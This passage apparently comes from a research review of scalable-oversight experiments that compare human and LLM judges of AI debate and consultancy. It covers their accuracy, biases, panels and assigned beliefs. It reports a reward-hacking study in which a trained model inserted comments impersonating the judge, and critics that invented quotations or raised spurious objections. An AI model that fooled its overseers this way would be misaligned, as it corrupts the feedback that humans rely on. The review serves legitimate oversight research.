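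The later study's figures also allow the first kind of comparison. Participants with the right general belief finished 12 points higher after debate than after consultancy, and those with the wrong one finished 10 points higher, so the benefit was about the same for both groups. The earlier study found gains of 15 and 5 points respectively, but that difference could also be due to chance, so the two studies may not disagree.

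The most obvious difference between the studies is how familiar the judges were with the topics. By the time of the first study, people had spent years hearing arguments about masks and vaccines, and the researchers had selected judges with clear opinions. Carro and colleagues chose unfamiliar topics, partly because people who know little about a subject are less prone to favour evidence for what they already believe. Their participants' average confidence before the debate was below 60 out of 100, so many of the "wrong beliefs" in that study were probably weak hunches, which should be much easier to change than a conviction about vaccines.

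Carro and colleagues note that their participants also started with lower accuracy than those in the COVID-19 study, but gained more from debate. Since the COVID-19 judges finished at 70.1% and gained less than 16 points, they must have started at about 54% or higher. Some of them could have checked the debaters' claims against what they already knew about the pandemic, which someone who has never heard of mirror life can't do.

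The number of sessions also matters. The COVID-19 judges each completed several and could learn how the advisers tended to argue, whereas participants in the later study had one attempt and no training. Their 58% may be closer to what an ordinary person would manage the first time they tried the format. Developers who used debate for oversight would presumably train their judges, so the COVID-19 study is more realistic in this respect.

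The advisers may also have contributed to the lower scores. Claude Opus 4.5 is more capable than GPT-4o, and its arguments for false statements may have been harder to see through. An experiment that gave the same judges both familiar and unfamiliar claims, with the same advisers, could show how much of the difference comes from the judges' beliefs.

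## Human and LLM judges compared

Three of the studies with human judges also used LLM judges, with mixed results. Khan and colleagues found that people judged debates more accurately than LLMs did. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, people and GPT-4o did about equally well. Persona judges, which are LLMs told to judge as a person with a given background and beliefs, did better than either. Most of the LLMs that Carro and colleagues tested did far better than people, but debate improved people's answers and usually did not improve the LLMs'.

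| Study | Judges | Before the debate, or unaided | After debate | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | People | 60% | 88% | 78% |
| | LLM | 48% | 76% | 54% |
| Rahman and colleagues | People | 63.2% | 70.1% | 60.0% |
| | GPT-4o, no persona | | 69.8% | |
| | Persona judges | | 78.5% | |
| Carro and colleagues | People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| | GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | |
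| | Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | |
| | GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | |
| | Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 76.6% |
| | Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | |

Only LLMs judged the climate claims in Rahman's study, so it compares them with people only on COVID-19 claims. In Carro's study, GPT-5.2's improvement and Gemma's decline were statistically significant, while Claude's decline after debate narrowly missed significance (p = .068). Two other small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, also became less accurate, but not significantly.

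### Three measures of a good judge

Final accuracy matters most to someone who needs a judge for these questions, but it doesn't show whether debate helped, because a judge who knew the answers beforehand would also score well.

The gain in percentage points measures what debate added, but judges who start with high accuracy have less room to improve. GPT-5.2 was right 84.9% of the time before the debates, so it could have gained at most about 15 points, less than the 16 that people gained in the same study.

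A third measure, the share of errors removed, allows for this:

$$\text{share of errors removed} = \frac{\text{after} - \text{before}}{100 - \text{before}}$$

The gains and shares below are calculations from the published accuracies, not figures that the papers report.

| Judges | Final accuracy | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan: people | 88% | 28 | 70% |
| Khan: LLM | 76% | 28 | 54% |
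| Rahman: people | 70.1% | 6.9 | 19% |
| Carro: people | 57.6% | 16.3 | 28% |
| Carro: GPT-5.2 | 90.4% | 5.6 | 37% |
| Carro: Claude Sonnet 4 | 79.0% | −6.3 | −43% |

In Khan's study, people and the LLM gained equally from debate, but people finished with higher accuracy and removed a larger share of their errors. In Carro's study, people gained the most points, but GPT-5.2 finished with higher accuracy and removed a larger share of its errors. Claude's −43% means it made 43% more errors after the debates than before them.

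The share of errors removed treats 100% accuracy as achievable, although some questions may be faulty. Khan and colleagues use a related measure, performance gap recovered, which replaces the 100% with the accuracy of a judge who can read the story. The LLM scored 92.5% when it could read the story, so it recovered about 62% of the gap. For people, using the 89% that annotators scored on the hard questions would give 97%. That is too high, because the researchers kept only questions that every unhurried annotator had answered correctly, so the real ceiling was probably above 89%. The figure for people lies between 70% and 97%, depending on the ceiling.

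A judge who starts below 50% accuracy can remove errors by guessing. Carro's participants started at 41.3%, and tossing a coin would have removed about 15% of their errors on average. When a judge starts with high accuracy, a few answers can change the percentage of errors removed a lot. GPT-5.2's 37% error reduction is a drop from about 30 errors to 19 in 198 judgements.

The largest difference between Khan's human and LLM judges was in consultancy, where people gained 18 points and the LLM gained 6. By the scoring formula for consultancy, people believed the consultant 56 percentage points more often when it was right than when it was wrong. The LLM could hardly tell an honest consultant from a dishonest one, with a difference of only 8 points. As a result, debate's advantage over consultancy was larger for the LLM (22 points) than for people (10 points).

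### Starting accuracy and changes of mind

Carro counts the judges who switched answers in each direction. Dividing each count by the number of judges who could have switched that way leads to a different conclusion than the change in accuracy does.

| Judges | Right before debate | Of those, switched to wrong | Wrong before debate | Of those, switched to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38 | 4 (10.5%) | 54 | 19 (35%) |
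| Claude Sonnet 4 | 162 | 17 (10.5%) | 28 | 5 (18%) |

People and Claude abandoned right answers at the same rate, but Claude started with far more of them. This is the main reason Claude's accuracy fell while people's rose. A smaller reason is that people corrected wrong answers about twice as often as Claude did.

Let $x$ be a judge's accuracy before the debate, $a$ the share of right answers that the judge abandons, and $c$ the share of wrong answers that the judge corrects. Then

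$$\text{accuracy after} = x(1-a) + (1-x)c$$

If Claude had started at 41.3% and switched answers at its rates in the table, it would have finished at about 47%, a gain of 6 points. If people had started at Claude's 85.3% and switched at their own rates, they would have finished at about 81%, a loss of 4 points. Debate leaves accuracy unchanged when the starting accuracy $x$ equals $c/(a+c)$, which is 77% for people and 63% for Claude, and lowers it when the starting accuracy is higher.

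Real judges wouldn't keep exactly the same rates. The 28 statements that Claude got wrong may have been faulty or unusually hard, and so difficult to correct. Five corrections are also too few to estimate a rate precisely. But the calculation shows that a rise for people and a fall for an LLM aren't enough to establish that people evaluate arguments better.

Human judges and Claude differed more after consultancy. The humans abandoned 44% of their right answers and corrected 41% of their wrong ones, compared with 14% and 23% for Claude. A single adviser influenced Claude less, perhaps because it often had the facts already.

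### Other differences between the human and LLM judges

**Training.** Khan's human judges practiced for a week with feedback, and the researchers then dropped 9 of the 30. The researchers revised the LLM judge's prompt several times but included no examples of judged debates in the main comparison. In a separate test on other questions, adding a few examples with the correct answers raised GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy by 6 points, half the 12-point gap between people and the LLM. Adding more examples did not raise it further.

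Khan and colleagues also further trained (fine-tuned) GPT-3.5-Turbo on 569 samples from the debates between people that Michael and colleagues had collected. Training it to give only the letter of the right answer made it as accurate as Claude 2.1, which had been the better judge, but training it to imitate the human judges' written reasoning made it less accurate. Khan and colleagues suspect that weighing arguments is hard for these models and that imitating human reasoning made this harder.

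Carro's participants, by contrast, had no training at all.

Khan's human and LLM judges answered the same 47 questions with an adviser, so their accuracies after debate are directly comparable. The 60% accuracy for unaided people was measured on 24 other questions. If unaided people would have scored only 50% on the 47 questions, debate raised their accuracy by 38 percentage points instead of 28, which is more than the LLM gained. The share of errors removed would change much less, from 70% to 76%.

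Comparisons between studies are less reliable still. GPT-4o was right after 69.8% of debates about COVID-19 and 84.9% of debates about obscure technology. People scored 70.1% and 57.6% respectively, so the topic that was easier for GPT-4o was harder for them. The debaters differed too, but the gap between people and GPT-4o is clearly not the same for every subject.

The facts behind Carro's statements were probably in the LLMs' training data, which would explain why the commercial models scored at least 84% before reading any arguments. In Khan's study, the unaided LLM scored 48%, which suggests that it had not memorised the stories or the answers. Carro and colleagues think debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, and less when judges must give up a belief they already hold.

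Khan and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in earlier tests without a hidden text. When GPT-4 both debated and judged questions from ten standard benchmarks, debate was less accurate on nine of them than the best method of having the model answer alone. The exception was TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. Claude 2 did no better on exam questions when it judged debates between copies of GPT-4, a more capable model, than when it answered alone. Judges who can see the whole question can ignore the debaters and rely on their own answer.

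**Selection by belief.** Carro and colleagues wanted about half their participants to hold the wrong general belief about a topic. The original sample was fairly balanced, but where it wasn't, they removed people at random from the larger group. Human accuracy before the debates therefore depends partly on this balancing. They did not balance the LLMs in the table above, which answered from what they had learned in training.

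Khan's LLM results date from December 2023 and January 2024, so we can't assume that the human lead in that study holds for current models. Carro's judges include some much newer models, but they also faced a more capable debater, Claude Opus 4.5.

Carro and colleagues suggest that the size of the capability gap between judge and debaters matters. Kenton and colleagues had found that debate could reduce accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close to the debater in capability, and the small open models too weak to evaluate its arguments. This explanation doesn't fit every result. GPT-5.2 is also a strong model, and people probably had the largest gap in knowledge, yet both improved. Carro and colleagues call the explanation tentative because they didn't vary the gap independently of other factors.

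### Errors specific to LLM judges

Khan and colleagues identified several biases in their LLM judges. One was **position bias**, a preference for an answer because of where it appears. GPT-3.5-Turbo was especially prone to it, and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual chat training, always predicted A.

To correct for this, the researchers had the LLM judge each debate twice, with the answers and arguments swapped the second time, and averaged the scores. If the judge chooses A both times, it is right once and wrong once, so the debate adds half a point to its score, and a judge that always chose A would score 50%. Averaging stops position bias from inflating the judge's accuracy, but the judge still fails to decide the debates where it chooses the same position twice on their merits.

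Swapping the order was easy because the researchers had written the debaters' prompts without letters or names, so that no argument would refer to "debater A". A person can't judge the same debate twice with a fresh mind, so the researchers could only randomise the order for human judges. Randomising balances the bias over many judgements but doesn't show which verdicts depended on the order.

It's unclear how much less position bias people showed than the LLMs. The paper describes people's bias as minimal in contrast to the LLMs' in one place, but in another as similar to GPT-4-Turbo's and larger when there was no debate to read. In both places, it reports more bias in GPT-3.5-Turbo than in people.

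To test for length bias, the researchers held a tournament between debaters told to write 100, 200 or 300 words per argument. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, ratings rose with length. In initial experiments, this preference had made it hard to tell whether a new prompting method produced better arguments or just longer ones. Word limits solved the problem in the experiment by giving both sides about the same space, but they don't remove the preference, which could affect results again if developers used such a judge without limits.

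LLM judges also tended to believe unverified quotations, despite instructions not to trust them. To measure this, the researchers took debates on 150 questions and relabelled one side's genuine quotations as unverified. With the original prompt, accuracy hardly changed, whichever side's quotations they relabelled. They then rewrote the prompt to explain the quotation check more explicitly and to remind the judge about it during its reasoning. With the new prompt, the judge did use the labels, and accuracy rose when the dishonest side's quotations were marked unverified and fell when the honest side's were.

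GPT-3.5-Turbo became significantly less accurate as a judge after more than two rounds of debate, which Khan and colleagues attribute to its limited ability to weigh arguments. Letting an LLM question the debaters also reduced LLM judges' accuracy, whereas human judges did equally well with and without questions. The LLM judges showed no obvious tendency to favour debaters built from the same model as themselves, a bias found in other research.

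### Confidence

GPT-4-Turbo was consistently overconfident when it judged the same transcripts as Khan's human judges, who were underconfident in debates. The researchers measured the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the letters A and B. The model also showed position bias, sometimes changing its verdict when the answers were swapped. It was less confident on average when this happened, but in 25% of cases it was more than 98% confident despite reversing its decision.

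This limits the usefulness of accepting only confident verdicts. Keeping only the debate judgements made with at least 75% confidence raised human accuracy to 94%. The LLM judge was more accurate in debate than in consultancy at every confidence threshold, but even its most confident verdicts were not very accurate, especially in consultancy.

In Carro's study, judges rated their own confidence. People became more confident after a consultancy, in which they heard one-sided advice, but no more accurate. Claude's average confidence fell after consultancy, from 85% to 81%, but its accuracy fell further, from 84% to 77%.

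Rahman and colleagues found that a consultant could make people more confident in a mistake. Among mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after a session, confidence rose by 20.0% with a consultant and by 9.9% with debaters.

### LLMs told what to believe

Carro and colleagues wanted to compare people with false beliefs to LLMs with false beliefs, but most of the models already had the correct information. They therefore used the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before its task, to give each LLM judge a belief about the general topic. Half the judges received a true belief and half a false one.

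This brought the models' average accuracy before the debates down to between 50% and 54%. After the debates, GPT-4o had improved from 53.8% to 60.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3% to 60.1%. The changes for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude were small and not statistically significant. The averages hide large differences in how judges with false beliefs responded:

| Judges with the false general belief | Right before debate | Right after debate |
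|---|---|---|
| People | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5% | 20.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.1% | 7.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.7% | 5.6% |

After reading a debate, Claude and GPT-5.2 moved further towards the belief they had been told to hold, even when it was false and one of the debaters was arguing for the truth. Consultancy moved Claude away from the belief. Claude's accuracy fell from 92% to 75% when the belief was true and rose from 11% to 21% when it was false, as if it deferred to the adviser whatever it had been told to believe.

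This would be stubbornness in a person, but it may not be in an LLM judge. The judge's instructions were to respond authentically from the assigned point of view, but also to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that these instructions might be hard for a model to reconcile. The debates may also have made the role easier to play. Each debater argued in line with one of the general beliefs, so the judge could tell from the transcript which specific answer matched its own belief.

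Before the debates, LLMs also chose the specific answer that matched their assigned general belief 87% of the time, while people chose the one that matched their own belief 67% of the time. Someone who doubts that supersonic aircraft exist may still know about a particular law, while a model playing a doubter may not use that information.

To see whether they could make assigned beliefs influence the small open models' answers more strongly, the researchers also changed the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. They had each model answer 50 science-related questions in the role of, say, a physicist or someone afraid of flying, and compared its activations with those it produced as a normal assistant. The difference gave a direction, $\mathbf{v}$, associated with that persona. While the model judged a debate, they adjusted its activations $\mathbf{h}$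 at eight layers:

$$\mathbf{h} \leftarrow \mathbf{h} - \mathbf{v}\,\min(\langle \mathbf{h}, \mathbf{v}\rangle - \tau,\, 0)$$

Here $\langle \mathbf{h}, \mathbf{v}\rangle$ measures how strongly the persona is present. If it is below a threshold $\tau$, the formula adds just enough of $\mathbf{v}$ to bring it up to $\tau$, and otherwise it changes nothing.

By itself this worked poorly, with answers matching the intended belief only 58% of the time. The match rate was 76% when the prompt stated the belief, and 79% when the two methods were combined with a demographic profile. Debate didn't significantly improve accuracy for any of the open models under any method, and accuracy fell by 8 to 11 points on average.

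Personas had the opposite effect in Rahman's study, raising accuracy from 69.8% to 78.5%. Both studies gave judges beliefs through prompts, but Carro and colleagues suggest that their prompts overrode more of the models' existing knowledge. The 8.7-point difference from personas alone is larger than many of the differences between people and LLMs in these studies, so accuracy figures for LLM judges mean little without the wording of the prompt.

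### Panels of LLM judges

Pooling verdicts raised the accuracy of Khan's human judges in debates by 7 to 10 points, but it helped the LLM less. When GPT-4-Turbo judged each debate three times, with some randomness in its answers, the majority verdict was about 4 points more accurate than a single verdict. More votes made no further difference.

Repeated runs of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, and all the LLM's votes were based on the same transcript, whereas the human judges had read different ones. In consultancy, pooling made the LLM up to half a point less accurate but made people more accurate. The human improvement is not very surprising, because consultants were assigned sides at random, so a pool of judges had usually heard from both sides, much as in a debate.

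Carro and colleagues tested panels of three or seven LLMs with assigned beliefs. They ran every debate past one panel in which judges with true beliefs had a majority of one and another in which judges with false beliefs did. If every judge voted according to its assigned belief, the panels would be right exactly half the time, whatever their size. The results for three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 were close to that:

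| Method | Before debate | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Simple vote | 50.5% | 53.8% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 52.5% | 55.3% |
| Discussion, then individual answers | 51.1% | 50.0% |

A fourth method, discussion in which the judges had to reach a consensus, reduced accuracy the most, from 49.0% to 44.0%, a statistically significant drop. The drop came from panels where most judges held the true belief, whose accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%.

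In the transcripts, judges tended to conform. In three-judge panels without a consensus rule, 25% of judges who were in the minority after the debate changed their answer during the discussion, compared with 8% of those in the majority. With the rule, the figures were 54% and 5%. The researchers had arranged for half of the majorities to start with a false belief, which weakens the case for following them.

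Wrong majorities may have had more influence than right ones. In the three-judge panels, minority judges with a true belief abandoned the right answer 25.8% of the time, while those with a false belief adopted it 17.7% of the time. Carro and colleagues suggest that this could challenge the assumption that lies are harder to tell than to refute. The evidence is weak because the difference wasn't significant after they accounted for the judges' confidence. They also note that judges with false beliefs may have followed their prompts more firmly.

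Increasing the panel from three judges to seven produced no significant improvement with any method. The largest difference was for votes weighted by confidence, which finished at 62.1% with seven judges and 55.3% with three. The seven-judge panels were already ahead before the debate, so the debate doesn't explain the difference.

Making the panels more varied helped more than making them larger. The researchers built mixed panels from five different models and gave each judge a made-up demographic profile. In panels of seven, discussion raised the mixed group's accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of seven copies of Claude fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. Minority judges in the mixed panels were more likely to move towards the right answer (27.8%) than away from it (11.1%).

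It isn't clear whether the different models or the different profiles produced this benefit, because the researchers changed both together. They also didn't test simple voting with mixed panels. Since voting beat discussion for copies of the same model, mixed panels might have done just as well by voting without discussion.

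## Experiments that replace human judges with LLMs

Because a human study of a few hundred sessions can take most of a year, researchers have tested many variations of debate and consultancy with only LLM judges. These experiments can show whether a result depends on a text hidden from the judge, a weak baseline or a particular set of questions. They indicate how people would judge only if LLMs and people tend to make the same mistakes.

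### Nine tasks and four judges

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro as the adviser and had four models judge it: Gemma 7B (the weakest), GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each of the nine tasks had 128 questions with two possible answers. In three tasks, the adviser could see a source text that the judge could not. In five others, which covered mathematics, logic, exam questions, common misconceptions and graduate-level science, the judge had the same information as the adviser. The ninth used questions with images, which the judge could also see.

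Debate was more accurate than consultancy on all nine tasks. (The paper is inconsistent about whether the difference was statistically significant for the questions with images.) The comparison with judges who answered alone was less favourable:

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, text hidden | Debate compared with answering alone, nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
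| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues rely most on the results from the two judges of intermediate ability, since Gemma was probably too weak to follow the arguments and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. Debate helped those two judges only slightly or not at all when no information was hidden from them. Even GPT-3.5's improvement is weak evidence because, with four judges tested, at least one p-value that low would occur by chance about 14% of the time if the tests were independent.

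Khan and colleagues' finding that more persuasive debaters make judges more accurate also looked weaker on these tasks. The effect remained when a text was hidden from the judge, but it was small and inconsistent when nothing was hidden.

Some of the judges' mistakes may be specific to LLMs. Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly. Twelve were about logic puzzles built from simple statements such as "Fae is a cat", and in 11 of these the judge made a logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. Khan's human judges more often erred because the honest debater had chosen poor quotations. The tasks are very different, but a careful person could probably follow the short chains of statements in these puzzles.

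This fits the suggestion that judging debates is unfamiliar to models trained mostly to answer questions, as does the finding that judges were more biased towards an answer's position in debates than in the other formats. But giving judges six worked examples produced no significant improvement, so if unfamiliarity is the problem, a few examples don't fix it. Telling judges to reason step by step before deciding made no difference or reduced accuracy. Kenton and colleagues suspect that weaker judges then relied on their own reasoning instead of the advisers' better reasoning.

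If LLMs are worse than people at judging debates, these experiments underestimate how much debate could help people. The LLM results alone can't show whether this is the case, because people may also find debates hard to judge.

### Letting the consultant choose its answer

Kenton and colleagues think consultancy is probably easy to beat when the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time, which would make debate's advantage over it less meaningful.

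In **open consultancy**, which Fabien Roger proposed in 2024, the consultant chooses which answer to defend. This isolates a different risk, that the judge will approve the model's own mistakes. Kenton and colleagues tested it without running new sessions, by asking Gemini 1.5 Pro each question directly and keeping only the consultancies in which it had defended the answer it gave. Its answers were right for 88% of questions with a hidden text, 84% of text questions with nothing hidden and 71% of questions with images. They built **open debate** in the same way, with one debater defending the model's answer and an opponent defending the other.

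In open consultancy, judges were about as likely to accept the consultant's choice when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, they accepted right choices a little less often but rejected far more of the wrong ones.

Overall accuracy can hide this benefit. Let $s$ be the share of questions on which the adviser chooses the right answer, $a$ the share of right choices that the judge accepts, and $c$ the share of wrong choices that the judge rejects. Then

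$$\text{accuracy} = s\,a + (1-s)\,c$$

If the adviser is right 88% of the time, a judge who always agrees is also right 88% of the time but never catches a mistake. A judge who accepts 90% of right choices and rejects 60% of wrong ones is right 86.4% of the time (0.88 × 0.90 + 0.12 × 0.60). But if these verdicts were used as rewards in training, the judge who always agrees would reward every mistake the model made. On the tasks with a hidden text, open consultancy produced higher overall accuracy than open debate.

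All the human studies that compared debate with consultancy assigned the consultant an answer to argue for. The closest human test of open consultancy is Bowman and colleagues' trial of an error-prone chat assistant. That trial had no debate condition, so nobody knows whether an opponent would have helped people catch the assistant's mistakes.

### Two one-sided cases

Debate gives a judge two advantages over hearing a single consultant: evidence for both answers, and a chance to see each side respond to the other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, by Arnesen, Rein and Michael, introduces **double consultancy** to separate these advantages. Two consultants write their cases without seeing each other's, and the judge reads both together.

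The experiment used 433 questions about stories hidden from the judge. The advisers were versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and the judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo fine-tuned on human verdicts.

| Format | What the judge sees | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One side's case | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Each side's case separately, with the two results averaged | 72% |
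| Double consultancy | Both cases together, written independently | 75% |
| Debate | Both cases together, with replies to the opponent | 77% |

Debate scores nine points higher than single consultancy, and seven of those points remain when neither side sees the other's arguments. Most of the benefit here comes from the judge hearing both sides, and little comes from rebuttal. Either these small models refuted each other poorly or the judge made little use of their refutations.

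Having an opponent may matter more in training. Arnesen and colleagues trained some models to win debates and others to persuade the judge as lone consultants. Judges became 4 points more accurate as the debaters improved, but their accuracy did not rise as the consultants improved. By the end of training, the debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than at the start. The consultants seemed to quote less, and 98% of what they quoted in their second speech repeated quotes from their first.

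None of the studies that compared people's judgements in debate and consultancy included double consultancy, so they can't show how much of debate's 10-point advantage, in both Michael's study and Khan's, came from rebuttal. Parrish and colleagues used a similar setup in 2022, when their judges read arguments from two writers who hadn't seen each other's work. Adding rebuttals made very little difference to those judges, much as with the LLM, although the human judges could also look at the story.

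### When a critic helps a weak judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate beats a tougher baseline, open consultancy with nothing hidden. One model, the proposer, solves a problem and defends its solution. In debate, a second copy of the model acts as critic and says whether it agrees. The judge then marks the solution right or wrong. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 abstract puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test.

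Accuracy would flatter a judge who approves everything when most solutions are right, so they scored judges by macro-F1. For each verdict ("right" or "wrong"), this combines precision $P$, the share of such verdicts that are correct, with recall $R$, the share of such solutions that the judge identifies:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Macro-F1 is the average of the two $F_1$ scores, one for right solutions and one for wrong solutions. If 70% of solutions are right, a judge who approves them all has 70% accuracy but a macro-F1 of 41%, because the $F_1$ score for wrong solutions is zero.

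| Debaters and judge | Problems | Change in macro-F1, debate minus consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) |

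Where debate helped, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. Where debate didn't help, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion without checking it. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict, it had done its own checking 82% of the time in consultancy but only 31% in debate. The experiment can't show whether the critic's advantage or the judge's checking matters more, because there were only five pairings and the same two lacked both. The gain for the first pairing fell to 7.3 points when the researchers simplified the judge's prompt.

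Replacing the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the 122B model used for the debaters cut debate's advantage from 14.0 points to 3.3. The advantage shrank because the stronger judge did much better without debate but no better with it. This supports the idea that a critic helps most when it has information the judge lacks.

The critic's first message produced nearly all the benefit, and later rebuttals added nothing measurable. Elasky and colleagues tried a form of double consultancy on the code problems, in which two consultants each produce and defend their own solution. The larger judge did no better with two consultants than with one, and the smaller judge did worse. These two consultants could defend the same wrong answer, so this doesn't contradict Arnesen's result.

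Human judges might well meet the first condition, because a capable critic will often know more than they do. It is less certain that they would meet the second, because the non-programmers who judged arguments about code in the New York University pilots hardly used the search box they were given.

### Advisers who can change their minds

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) replaced competitive debate with a joint attempt to find the answer. Two different models answer a question independently. If they disagree, each looks for the crux, the point on which the disagreement depends, and may then adopt the other's answer. They stop when they agree or after five rounds, and a weaker model gives the final answer.

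The researchers used 620 cases from difficult exams in which exactly one of the two adviser models had started with the right answer. The weak judges averaged 19.6% accuracy alone, 49.2% with debate, 57.0% with double consultancy and 62.1% with the new method. Double consultancy beat debate in 8 of the 12 combinations of judge, advisers and exam. Picking one of the two advisers' answers at random would have scored 50%, so debate did little to help these judges choose between them.

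The new method's success doesn't depend much on the judge. Each pair of advisers reached agreement in at least 96% of its cases, and the judge accepted the agreed answer in 605 of the 607 cases where the paper reports its response. Accuracy therefore depended almost entirely on which adviser conceded. Always siding with the more accurate adviser would have scored 64.6% on average, slightly more than the method did.

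Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers are honest. If people also accepted nearly every answer that both models agreed on, they would offer no protection when both models gave the same wrong answer. A human study would need to include such cases to find out whether people ever object.

### Training against the judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained models on the judge's verdicts in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Of the other experiments in this section, only Arnesen's did this. RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback) is RLHF with an LLM's verdicts in place of human ratings. Reward hacking means learning to get high scores without doing the task well.

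The researchers trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the baseline, the model wrote a solution, and its reward was the share of eight judge votes that called the answer right. In debate, the same model also played a critic, whose reward was the remaining share. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only for measurement.

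In the baseline, rewards kept rising while solutions became less accurate. The model learned to insert comments impersonating the judge or the critic, which appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete. With debate, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held up. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate, 72.6% in the baseline and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Debate's stability is probably more useful than its higher peak, since developers without the correct answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

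This worked only with a limit on the length of the criticisms. In early runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time. The researchers then limited critics to between 50 and 150 words, which prevented them from explaining subtle errors fully.

With a deliberately weakened judge, the critic invented quotations and claimed that the solver had misread the question. Letting the solver reply made this judge more reliable, though it had not helped the standard judge. Rebuttal may therefore be more useful when debaters have learned to bluff than it appears in tests without training. Training against an LLM judge can also teach debaters to exploit its errors. Wells and colleagues (2026) found this in a similar experiment that Kenton and colleagues describe, where the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

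A person probably wouldn't be fooled by a solution that includes a fake verdict written as if by the judge. But people have other weaknesses, and this experiment can't show what a model trained against human judges would learn. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that overseeing a superhuman system may involve different failures. They also suggest that developers may use each generation of models to judge the next, in which case the LLM judge wouldn't be a substitute for a person.

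### Do LLMs and people give the same verdicts?

Where the LLM is meant as a stand-in, researchers need to compare verdicts question by question. In this invented example, a person and two models judge the same eight debates:

| Judge | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Accuracy | Agreement with person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | 75% | |
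| Model 1 | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | 75% | 100% |
| Model 2 | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 75% | 50% |

All three have the same accuracy, but only Model 1 could replace the person. A debater trained against Model 2 would learn to use the arguments that fooled Model 2 in debates 2 and 5, where the person wasn't fooled. It would get no reward for the arguments that fooled the person in debates 3 and 6, so researchers would learn nothing from the training about the danger of those arguments.

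Rahman and colleagues compared human and LLM judges in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They had GPT-4o, with and without a persona, judge each of the COVID-19 claims that people had judged.

| Judge | Agreement with people after debate | Agreement with people after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no persona | 67.9% | 52.2% |
| GPT-4o with persona | 66.1% | 64.7% |

People and plain GPT-4o had almost identical accuracy after debate, at 70.1% and 69.8%. If their mistakes had been unrelated, they would still have agreed whenever both happened to be right or both wrong:

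$$0.701 \times 0.698 + 0.299 \times 0.302 \approx 0.58$$

The 67.9% agreement is therefore only about 10 points higher than two unrelated judges would reach. It would mean that GPT-4o and the human judges were both wrong in about 14% of cases. People were wrong in about 30%, so GPT-4o shared just under half of their mistakes. After consultancy, GPT-4o agreed with people barely more often than the 50% expected from a coin toss.

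Personas raised the model's accuracy after debate by 8.7 points but did not increase its agreement with the people it was imitating. In consultancy, they raised that agreement by 12.5 points.

Even two people would probably disagree sometimes, so their rate of agreement would be a fairer standard than 100%. According to the paper, the LLM judges received "identical interventions", which could mean the same transcripts or just the same format. If GPT-4o read new arguments, those could also explain some of the differences.

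### Training a better stand-in

One response is to train the LLM on human verdicts, as Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Arnesen and colleagues did this with GPT-4-Turbo, using judgements from the studies by Michael and by Khan. Before training, the model was overconfident and agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although the consultants were right only half the time. Training made it more accurate and better calibrated on judgements it hadn't seen, in both debate and consultancy.

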